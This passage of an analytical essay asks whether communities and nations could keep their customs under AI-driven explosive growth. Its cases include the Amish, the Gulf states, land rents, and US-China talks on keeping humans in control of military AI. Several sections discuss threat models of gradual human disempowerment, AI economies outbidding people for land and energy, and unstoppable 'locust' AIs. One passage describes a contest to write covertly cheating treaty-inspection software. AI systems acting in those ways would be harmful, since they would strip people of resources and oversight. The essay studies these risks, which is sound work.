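The Japanese got rich by working, but the citizens of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates got rich mainly from oil and gas, which need few workers. These countries are therefore closer to the republic of shareholders imagined earlier. Many citizens have comfortable government jobs, and they pay no income tax. The families that ruled before oil was discovered still rule, and Islam still shapes family law.

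Private life has changed more than the form of government. Families that used to herd animals or dive for pearls now live in air-conditioned cities, and in several Gulf countries women outnumber men at university. In Saudi Arabia, women had about seven children each around 1980 and now have between two and three.

In Qatar and the Emirates, the population has changed most. Only about one in ten residents is a citizen. The others are foreigners, who do nearly all the work in private companies and can rarely become citizens. The citizens have kept their way of life partly by excluding most of the inhabitants from it. A republic of shareholders would also be excluding most of its inhabitants if its machines turned out to be people.

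Oil also made rulers less dependent on their subjects' taxes. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how Kuwait's merchants, whose taxes had once supported the ruler, gave up most of their say in government in return for a share of the oil money. They kept their businesses and became far richer, but whether they kept their way of life depends on whether a say in government was part of it.

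### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group whose ancestors came to Pennsylvania from German-speaking Europe in the early 1700s. They consider new devices one at a time rather than rejecting machines in general. Each congregation has its own rules, which members review twice a year. According to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, farmers in most settlements use mechanical milkers and cooling tanks, though the most traditional still milk by hand. Many Amish will ride in a neighbour's car but won't own one, because owning a car can easily weaken a family's ties to the people next door.

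The Amish population has kept growing under this approach. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June, 2.5% more than a year earlier and 32% more than in 2017. In Yu's *Q&A* (2026), the Penn State researcher Cory Anderson says that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish stay. He found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years.

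The Amish therefore depend heavily on large families. If women had two children each and 85% of them stayed, each generation would be about 15% smaller than the last. A fall in birth rates like the one in rich countries could harm the Amish more than cars could.

Most Amish people lived on family farms until the 1960s. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (Foster, 1984) found that by 1982 only 31% of the employed male household heads in one large settlement were farmers, while 32% had non-traditional jobs, including factory work. The historian Steve Nolt explains in WVXU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy* (2024) that land became scarcer and more expensive from the 1980s, just as it was getting harder to make a living from a small farm. Many families turned to metalwork or furniture instead, but kept their church, dress and buggies.

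American law gives the Amish some room to live differently, within limits. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But New York fined an Amish school $20,000 in 2022 for not following the state's vaccination rules, and WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the Amish plaintiffs again this June. The court accepted that the burden on them "may be serious" but found it different from the one in *Yoder*. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

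The Amish are not really separate from everyone else. *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes them shopping and trading alongside their neighbours in Lancaster County, where measles has spread between the two groups. Some Amish families have become more open to vaccines as a result, and local clinics have given about 450 measles shots in Amish and conservative Mennonite communities.

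Of these cases, the Amish are the best evidence that a community can choose among technologies for generations and keep its way of life. However, they have done this by turning down part of the wealth, and they rely on other people to accept the parts of modern life that the Amish reject. For example, they won't serve in an army, so their neighbours defend them.

### Does wealth change people's values?

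Surveys give a broader picture than a few cases can. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000) used three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. The data covered 65 societies with about three-quarters of the world's population.

Inglehart and Baker found that people in richer societies generally put less weight on religion and obedience to authority, and more on tolerance, trust and expressing themselves. But a country's past still mattered. Differences in wealth did not fully explain why values differed between Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and formerly communist societies. As economies developed, values tended to move in similar directions from different starting points, and the gaps remained. The United States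 was much more religious than its income would suggest.

Research has found that people of different religions within a country differ much less in their values than people in different countries do. This is discouraging for small communities, because national schools, laws and media seem to draw minorities towards the majority's values. That may be why the Amish insist on their own schools.

In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values moved further apart over those forty years, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout, but geography came to matter more as countries near each other grew more alike.

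These studies suggest that a society can get rich without adopting Western values, but that its own values will probably change somewhat. They can't establish how much of that change comes from wealth, because education, city life and new kinds of work usually arrive at the same time. Inglehart and Baker attribute much of it to the kind of work people do. In their account, factory work weakens religious authority, and jobs that involve ideas and other people encourage self-expression. If they are right, wealth from machines that need no workers might change values less, or in a different direction. The Gulf countries are much more religious than most places with similar incomes, which is at least consistent with this.

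### From a few per cent to thirty

None of these societies had anything like explosive growth for long. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's economy grew about 2.4% a year from 1870 to 1913 and nearly tripled. At 30% a year, the same increase would take about four years, less time than most children spend in primary school.

The speed of growth might protect customs at first. Inglehart thought that people form their basic values while young and mostly keep them, so a society changes as one generation replaces another. Adults who lived through ten years of explosive growth might keep much the same beliefs, however rich they became. Whether customs lasted would depend more on their children. The economy would grow about 700-fold in the 25 years a new generation takes to grow up, and nobody has data on people with incomes 700 times their parents'.

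Rapid growth would also make it harder for a community to choose technologies carefully. An economy growing at 30% a year expands by 14% between one half-yearly meeting of an Amish congregation and the next. The members might have to judge dozens of new devices at a time, with no chance to see how the last ones had affected other people. They could refuse everything by default, which would be simple, but then they would no longer be choosing technologies one by one.

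The historical cases are a fair guide to what happens to customs when incomes double or triple. If growth is 30% a year, they are useful mainly for the first few years.

### The no-AGI zone

A community that doubts that its customs would survive in such an economy could try to stay outside it. Restrepo's proof that AGI wouldn't lower total wages depends on that option being available, even if nobody takes it.

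Suppose 1,000 people with the usual mix of skills move to a zone without AGI and work exactly as people did before it arrived. If people produced an average of $50,000 a year before AGI, the zone produces $50 million a year. The outside economy loses what these 1,000 people had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If those wages averaged only $40,000, the outside economy would lose $40 million and the world's total output would rise by $10 million. But in Restrepo's model, a competitive economy already arranges production in the best possible way, so the move can't raise total output. The 1,000 must therefore have been earning at least $50,000 on average before they moved.

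The argument implies that workers as a group would not lose out, but individual workers still could. A surgeon's pay could collapse as long as gardeners' pay rose enough to make up for it. The argument also assumes that a small zone can produce as much per person as the whole economy used to. A thousand people could run a good dairy, but they couldn't make their own antibiotics, tractors or spectacles. They would have to buy these by selling something to outsiders, who might not want their dairy products.

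More seriously, Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would then have to compete with the AGI economy for it and might lose.

### When the rent rises faster than income

Imagine a farming family in the zone that earns $100,000 a year before rent and pays $20,000 to rent its land. Its income grows 2% a year, as incomes did before AGI. Outside, the economy grows 30% a year, and rents grow at the same pace because landowners keep getting the same share of total output.

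| Year | Family's income | Rent | Left to live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | $104,000 | $34,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 | $108,000 | $57,000 | $51,000 |
| 6 | $113,000 | $97,000 | $16,000 |
| 7 | $115,000 | $125,000 | –$10,000 |

The family still farms as well as ever but has to leave in the seventh year. If rents rose by 10% a year instead, it could stay for about 21 years. It would also do better if food prices rose along with rents, but then people living on the old kind of wages would struggle to buy food.

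A family that owned its land would be safer. Restrepo notes that even if AGI didn't make land more plentiful, people's total income from work and from things like land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people in general, but tenants don't own the land they farm. Even owners would have some trouble. If a farm was worth $800,000 and its owners paid 1% of its market value in tax each year, a 30% annual rise in land prices would push the tax above $60,000 within eight years. Most American states avoid this by taxing farmland on its value for farming, but voters who don't farm could change that. A community with many children would also have trouble buying them farms at the new prices.

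Companies that build data centres for AI are already outbidding farmers in some places. In Kentucky, one family refused $26 million for half its farm, or more than $43,000 an acre, where the average was about $6,000. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* also reports that Mervin Raudabaugh turned down about $60,000 an acre and accepted about $7,200 an acre from a preservation programme. He still owns the land, but it can now be used only for farming. Developers in northern Virginia pay $2 million to $3 million an acre, and an estate agent quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* asks how anyone could refuse.

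These owners could refuse, and some did. But a community can't count on every member to refuse, and one sale can put a data centre in the middle of it. Raudabaugh's solution is stronger because it also binds whoever owns the farm after him.

The total land involved is still tiny. Jacobs, in *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land*, reports that new data centres will need about 40,000 acres worldwide over the next five years. If that area grew by 30% a year, it would take about 38 years to equal all the farmland in the United States. Better chips would delay this, while power stations, mines and robot factories would bring it forward. Restrepo thinks the harm to workers would be limited because AGI would also increase the supply of land and energy, for example by making poor land usable. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that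 human and AI economies could conflict over the Earth's finite energy, land and minerals unless the AI economy operates entirely in space.

### Would the property last?

The argument so far assumes, as economists usually do, that a farmer who owns land will keep it. But a title to land, like the dentist's shares in the robot factory, has value only while somebody enforces it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments may lose much of their reason to serve people. They think markets and states have served people fairly well largely because they couldn't function without human labour, spending and cooperation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and run the offices that apply the law. A ruler who treats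 them too badly risks a strike or a mutiny. If machines did all of this, the ruler could ignore citizens much more safely.

Even a government funded by oil still needs human soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. A fully automated state wouldn't have that check.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than ever, but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces or what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways although they have little power in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because companies stop producing things that only humans need.

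A community that wanted only to keep its language, worship and festivals could perhaps live with the relative form, but one that saw self-government as part of its way of life could not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test of how bad the loss of self-government would be, which is whether people could reverse it. People hand over decisions all the time, and this does no lasting harm if they can take them back. Disempowerment is permanent only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way of restoring it.

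Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, having the state tax the machines and support everyone, could make matters worse. Citizens now have some influence over the government because it depends on their taxes, but if they came to depend on its payments, it would have power over them. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing all this.

Critics have questioned how inevitable the process is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might be unable to interrupt that progress, because companies that profit from replacing workers will use their money to influence governments and public opinion. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, answers that humans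 will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This answer holds as long as elected politicians control the machines that carry out their laws.

Norway is some evidence that a government can have oil money and still answer to its people. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. But Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, so their government continued to depend on them.

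### Shares, cheap support and constitutions

Ownership would help a great deal with rising rents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a proposal by Sam Altman to tax capital instead of labour and use the money to give wealth and ownership directly to citizens. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. If the farming family also had shares whose dividends started at $20,000 a year and grew with the economy, those dividends would cover its rent every year. The family would then depend on income from the new economy to keep its old way of life, which some traditional communities might find hard to accept.

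Another reply is that looking after everyone would become very cheap. Giving 8 billion people $20,000 a year each would now take roughly three-quarters of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries. After a hundredfold increase in output, which takes under 18 years at 30% growth a year, the same payments would take less than 1%. Even a government or company that was only slightly generous could afford that, provided that food and housing hadn't become much more expensive.

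However, people don't always pay for something just because they can easily afford it. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2024 the main donor governments spent about half of that. Citizens have a stronger claim on their own government than foreigners do, but part of that claim comes from their votes, taxes and work.

Powerful AI-run companies may also have a selfish reason to respect human property. If they seized land from humans because humans were weak, the less powerful companies would worry about being next. All the companies might therefore prefer firm rules that protected everybody. Old people benefit from something similar today, since workers who expect to retire have good reason to leave pensioners' savings alone. But no AI system expects to become human, and the companies could agree to protect each other's property without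 protecting ours.

American history has an example of each outcome. The Amish have kept their farms for three centuries in a country that could easily have done without them. Over part of the same period, the government took most of the land that Native Americans still had. After Congress passed a law in 1887 to break up tribal holdings, their land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. The United States had a constitution and strong property rights throughout, but the two groups had different legal standing. The Amish owned their farms under the same law as everyone else and could vote, while many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924. The Amish were apparently protected by this standing rather than by their usefulness, which is encouraging for humans in an automated economy if they can keep the same standing.

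The Amish have mostly stayed out of politics, but Gerber (2026), in *The Amish have historically never voted. That's changing in Indiana*, reports that some are starting to vote out of concern for religious freedom. Other communities that want guarantees of land, shares or self-government would be wise to seek them before full automation, while a general strike could still halt the economy.

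## Whether competition leaves anyone able to choose

The Amish can refuse part of modern life because the United States enforces their property rights and defends the land they live on. A state that refused something on behalf of all its citizens would have no such protector. If it kept its people as they are and accepted slower growth, a rival that handed every task to machines, or filled its economy with digital minds, could outgrow it and eventually dictate to it. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy while they were still safe. In that case, no government could keep to a policy of high growth with unchanged people, even if the two were compatible.

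The argument works only if restraint slows growth a good deal, a larger rival is dangerous, and states can't agree on common limits.

### How farming spread

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous. If a valley could feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers (invented figures), the farmers would usually win a fight over it. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

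Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more diseases, so most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that nobody chose farming for humanity, so it wasn't really a mistake. A band of foragers could decide whether to plant crops but had no control over whether its neighbours did.

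The evidence for this account is thin. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no early farmer left memoirs explaining the decision, and he offers the story only as a plausible outline. He asks whether anyone could have chosen a different future beforehand, which he distinguishes from whether people approve of the outcome afterwards. Farmers' grandchildren may have thought farming natural, and digital minds that had come to love work might be equally content with their world.

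An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad, and some kinds of competition don't lead to one. Elections and markets, for example, can be competitive because people deliberately designed them that way.

### When relative size matters

Imagine two countries with economies of the same size. One keeps people in charge of the important tasks and grows 10% a year, which is very fast by today's standards. The other accepts no such limit and grows 30% a year.

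| Years | Restrained country's output (start = 1) | Unrestrained country's output (start = 1) | Restrained country's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 30% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 14 | 16% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 190 | 3% |
| 30 | 17 | 2,600 | 0.7% |

After 30 years the restrained country is 17 times as rich as it was, but it produces less than 1% of the two countries' combined output. This small share doesn't make its hospitals or schools any worse. But the country would have trouble buying scarce things that both countries want, such as land, energy or minerals, and it might have trouble defending itself.

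The result depends heavily on how much restraint slows growth. If the restrained country grew 28% a year instead of 10%, its rival would need about 45 years to become twice as large. A one-off loss matters even less, because a country that gives up 5% of its output but then grows as fast as its rival stays at 95% of the rival's size indefinitely.

Faster growth has changed the balance of power before. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and from the margins of world politics to a leading position. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. That looks too high, since the same gain relative to the rest of the world would take it to about 75%, but even that might well be enough to dominate everyone else. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that the most profound military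 changes come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, rather than from particular weapons. A country that refused the most productive uses of AI would therefore probably fall behind in defence as well.

A small country can still be safe for a time if attacking it is much harder than defending it, but a fixed advantage for the defender only delays the danger. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, the unrestrained country in the example above has them after about 14 years. If it needs a hundred times as much, it has to wait about 28 years.

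Some weapons let a small country do unbearable damage to a large one, which makes their relative size nearly irrelevant. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Assadi warns that this protection could disappear if somebody found a way to stop nuclear missiles. A country with a hundred times the research budget would be the most likely to find one.

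### Three ways to escape the pressure

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban a practice everywhere so that nobody would fall behind by giving it up. Countries might gradually form such a government, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would also have to last. Whoever ran it would make the choice, and they might not want to keep humans as they are.

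Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

Countries find such agreements harder to keep. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. It could take 60% of the land without a war. But the extra land would make it even stronger, and nothing would stop it from trying to take the rest later.

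Technology might help with this. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors, deposits that a country loses if it cheats, and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. But a 2015 programming contest showed how hard it would be to trust such a robot. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but cheated. The winning program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

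The remaining condition is a defensive advantage so strong that people can ignore their competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because for a long time nobody could reach them by ship. They didn't need to negotiate with anyone, but their safety depended on other people's ships staying bad. A restrained country next to an explosively growing one could hardly count on similar protection.

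### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures of his own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that countries also fail to coordinate if none forms, and a 50% chance that defence doesn't protect anyone if both fail. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the bound falls to 13.5%.

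The safeguards would probably fail together, because countries too suspicious to share a government are likely to be too suspicious to keep a demanding treaty. An optimist who gave each safeguard an 80% chance of working even when the others failed would get a much smaller bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If the second and third safeguards instead have a 50% and 70% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7%.

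The formula also assumes that without any of the safeguards, competition is certain to lead somewhere almost no one would have chosen. If it has an even chance of leading somewhere people would have accepted, the 15% becomes 7.5%. But a world government could fail to control competition, which would raise the probability. The calculation is most useful for showing what someone must believe to dismiss the danger.

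### Rich worlds with nobody in them

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which competition leads uploaded minds to outsource their thinking. They first rent modules that do arithmetic better than they can, then modules for language, and finally modules that make decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on thinking for itself does no harm, but it is less efficient than its rivals and loses out to them. The result might be an enormously productive economy of modules trading with each other, with no conscious minds.

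In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose humour, love, sport and art, because minds that do nothing but dull work produce more. Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as ways to show off a mind's quality, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could prove its quality using fewer resources.

Bostrom argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has so far, but he doesn't predict either outcome. Even if the losers survived in the same numbers but held a shrinking share of the world's wealth, much as in relative disempowerment, he thinks the result would be a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

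His preferred remedy is to change which minds succeed. Suppose a mind that does its own thinking produces 80 units a year and one that rents its faculties produces 100. A tax of 20 on the more productive mind leaves both with 80, and the state can use the money to support minds that do their own thinking. But a country without the tax will outgrow one that has it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

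This conclusion is too strong if Assadi is right that a good enough defence would let a country ignore its competitors. Bostrom himself allows that some people might survive a struggle by making a permanent bargain with the winning side. He also admits that a singleton could turn into an oppressive regime that nobody could escape.

### Can human values compete?

In the July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith accepts that human workers can't compete with machines in the long run but says that human values still might. A parent who can't fight can hire a security guard for her children, and her concern for them then directs the guard's work. In the same way, people could stay as they are while AI systems earned money and defended territory on their behalf.

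Carlsmith then separates two dangers that people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so both gain from an agreement to stop. The tax advisers who each felt compelled to buy a brain interface were in a similar position. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people make such agreements.

Agreements don't work against a rival that wants only to grow, which Carlsmith calls a "locust". A locust would burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner, while an AI that wanted to make paper clips would refuse because it would lose the material for them. Nobody could offer a locust a reason to stop, so people would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts or keep them from growing. That might take worldwide limits on reproduction, weapons or settling in space, which Carlsmith also finds frightening.

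How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is also mainly concerned with the very long run. Over the next few decades, arms races between ordinary governments are a more realistic threat to people's choices, and agreements could in principle stop them.

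The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge argued that human values came from harsh competition. Groups whose members help each other beat groups whose members don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Many kinds of plankton compete fiercely in much the same water, partly because when one species becomes very successful, others evolve to specialise in countering it.

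Millidge thinks values like ours need competitors that have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and can gain from trade. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that a rule such as "don't steal" is worth following. AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some might be far stronger than the rest, or clever enough to work out the best moment to betray each other. They could also merge, leaving no separate parties to cooperate.

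Several readers objected that such a society of AIs might have no place for humans. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody would want a world that contained only companies. This is the most serious gap in Millidge's argument. Farmers displaced foragers even though both loved their children. AI systems might likewise remain kind to one another while humans lost their land and influence. Millidge hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in the AIs' society, so even the future he hopes for may require people to change their bodies.

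### Is the future already written?

Mechanize, the company that wants to automate all work, goes further and says that humanity was never able to choose. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay it. Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs also had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out in grids, despite some 10,000 years of separation from the Old World.

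Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing could replace them, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They argue that full automation would be similarly irresistible, because a country without it would quickly fall far behind.

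The entrepreneur Luke Drago replied to Mechanize within weeks in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, though carts would have been useful even without animals to pull them. The Romans made an exceptionally durable concrete that later builders couldn't reproduce for many centuries. Drago also complains that Mechanize's claim is impossible to disprove. If people give up a technology, Mechanize can always say that it wasn't decisive, or that they will adopt it eventually.

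These examples show that societies can miss or neglect useful inventions, but not that they can do so safely. The Aztecs lost to the Spanish, although smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies mattered much more than the lack of carts. Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar power for decades while it was too expensive to compete, and larger-scale production made it cheap. Drago hopes to do the same for AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He thinks this has to start soon, while ordinary people still have enough money to be important customers.

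Solar power suggests a way out besides Assadi's three conditions. A few countries paid to develop it, and others then bought the panels because they were cheap, without a world government or binding treaty forcing them to. If AI that kept people in charge could become as productive as AI that replaced them, a country could adopt it without falling behind. Drago doesn't guarantee that this would work, and it would be much harder than making electricity cheap, because people who kept the essential tasks would eventually limit growth. Proposals to stop at tool AI have the same problem.

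Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment came up earlier, objects instead that Mechanize assumes humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now, when that could change. He sees a race between people building better ways to coordinate and people making human labour worthless. He also suspects that those who have staked their careers on full automation will try hard not to notice that there is a choice. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the choice exists. His point about coordination is stronger, because Mechanize's examples all come from a world without AI that could help negotiate or monitor a treaty.

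Even a delay can be worth having. If restrictions put off full automation by 30 years, the delay would last most of a working life and give people time to secure the shares and legal protections they would need afterwards.

### When restraint is affordable

Dafoe's work on technological determinism helps explain why both sides can find good examples. He argues that whether people can choose depends partly on the scale considered. Engineers and politicians plainly make choices about technology in particular cases, but over centuries and across many countries, military and economic competition weeds out choices that leave a society weaker. On this account, people have the most freedom when competition is mild or when a choice puts them at only a small disadvantage.

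The pressure on governments to adopt new technology also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt it partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed up adoption when the international system is more competitive. A peaceful period would therefore be the best time to agree on limits.

General wealth also gives people some freedom. In his interview, Assadi discusses Robin Hanson's idea that we live in a "dreamtime", a period when output grows faster than population and people are rich enough to keep beliefs and customs that don't help them compete. Explosive growth could extend this period by making everyone richer, or end it if digital minds multiplied faster than the economy grew and income per mind fell back to subsistence.

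The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best precedent for worldwide restraint. Countries agreed in 1987 to limit them, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Substitutes for CFCs in fridges and spray cans were affordable, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

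A country can also hold back alone, as Germany did with nuclear power. It closed its last reactors in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Assadi thinks such restrictions are a competitive disadvantage, because nuclear power is generally safer than fossil fuels and pollutes less. But the disadvantage to Germany was mostly more expensive and dirtier electricity for a time, rather than a permanently lower growth rate, so it didn't compound as in the example of the two countries.

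| Technology | Cost of giving it up | How easily others can detect it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small, once substitutes existed | Easily, from air samples | Almost every use ended |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, since other fuels exist | Easily | Some countries gave it up, others didn't |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a country with armed enemies | With difficulty | Nine countries have them |
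| Full automation | Possibly most of a country's growth | Data centres fairly easily, software hardly at all | Not yet known |

Full automation looks more like nuclear weapons than CFCs in how hard it would be to restrain. Restraint isn't quite as hopeless as Mechanize suggests, since most countries have never built nuclear weapons and the world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s. But many of the countries without them rely on an ally that has them, and no nuclear power has been willing to disarm while its rivals stayed armed. Restraint in altering people may be easier to sustain. Bans on cloning and heritable editing reduce a country's growth very little, because machines can supply the growth without either practice.

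### What the United States and China have agreed

Any worldwide limit on AI would need the support of the United States and China. Their one clear written commitment to human control covers only the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use these weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House included the agreement in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

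Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* that the two governments would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's one-page statement gave few details. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

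The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let it carry out major military actions by itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presented Bessent's account alongside a vaguer one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI stays under human control. Xi's statement was a proposal and didn't mention military operations.

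Neither government seems to have put the agreement Bessent described into writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The governments would have to settle which operations are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds counts as involved. Unwritten deals between them have a poor record. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) noted that several had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to.

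Even if both countries fully kept to the Shenzhen agreement, they would still be free to automate every civilian job, alter their citizens and create digital minds. Bessent said competition over AI would continue, and the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips days before.

A country with a lead has some freedom to slow down alone. Suppose that being a year ahead in AI made the American economy 30% larger than an otherwise equal Chinese one. If China grew 30% a year, the United States could grow 20% and stay ahead for a little over three years, which might be long enough to negotiate a treaty. Trump, however, has said he wants to keep the lead.
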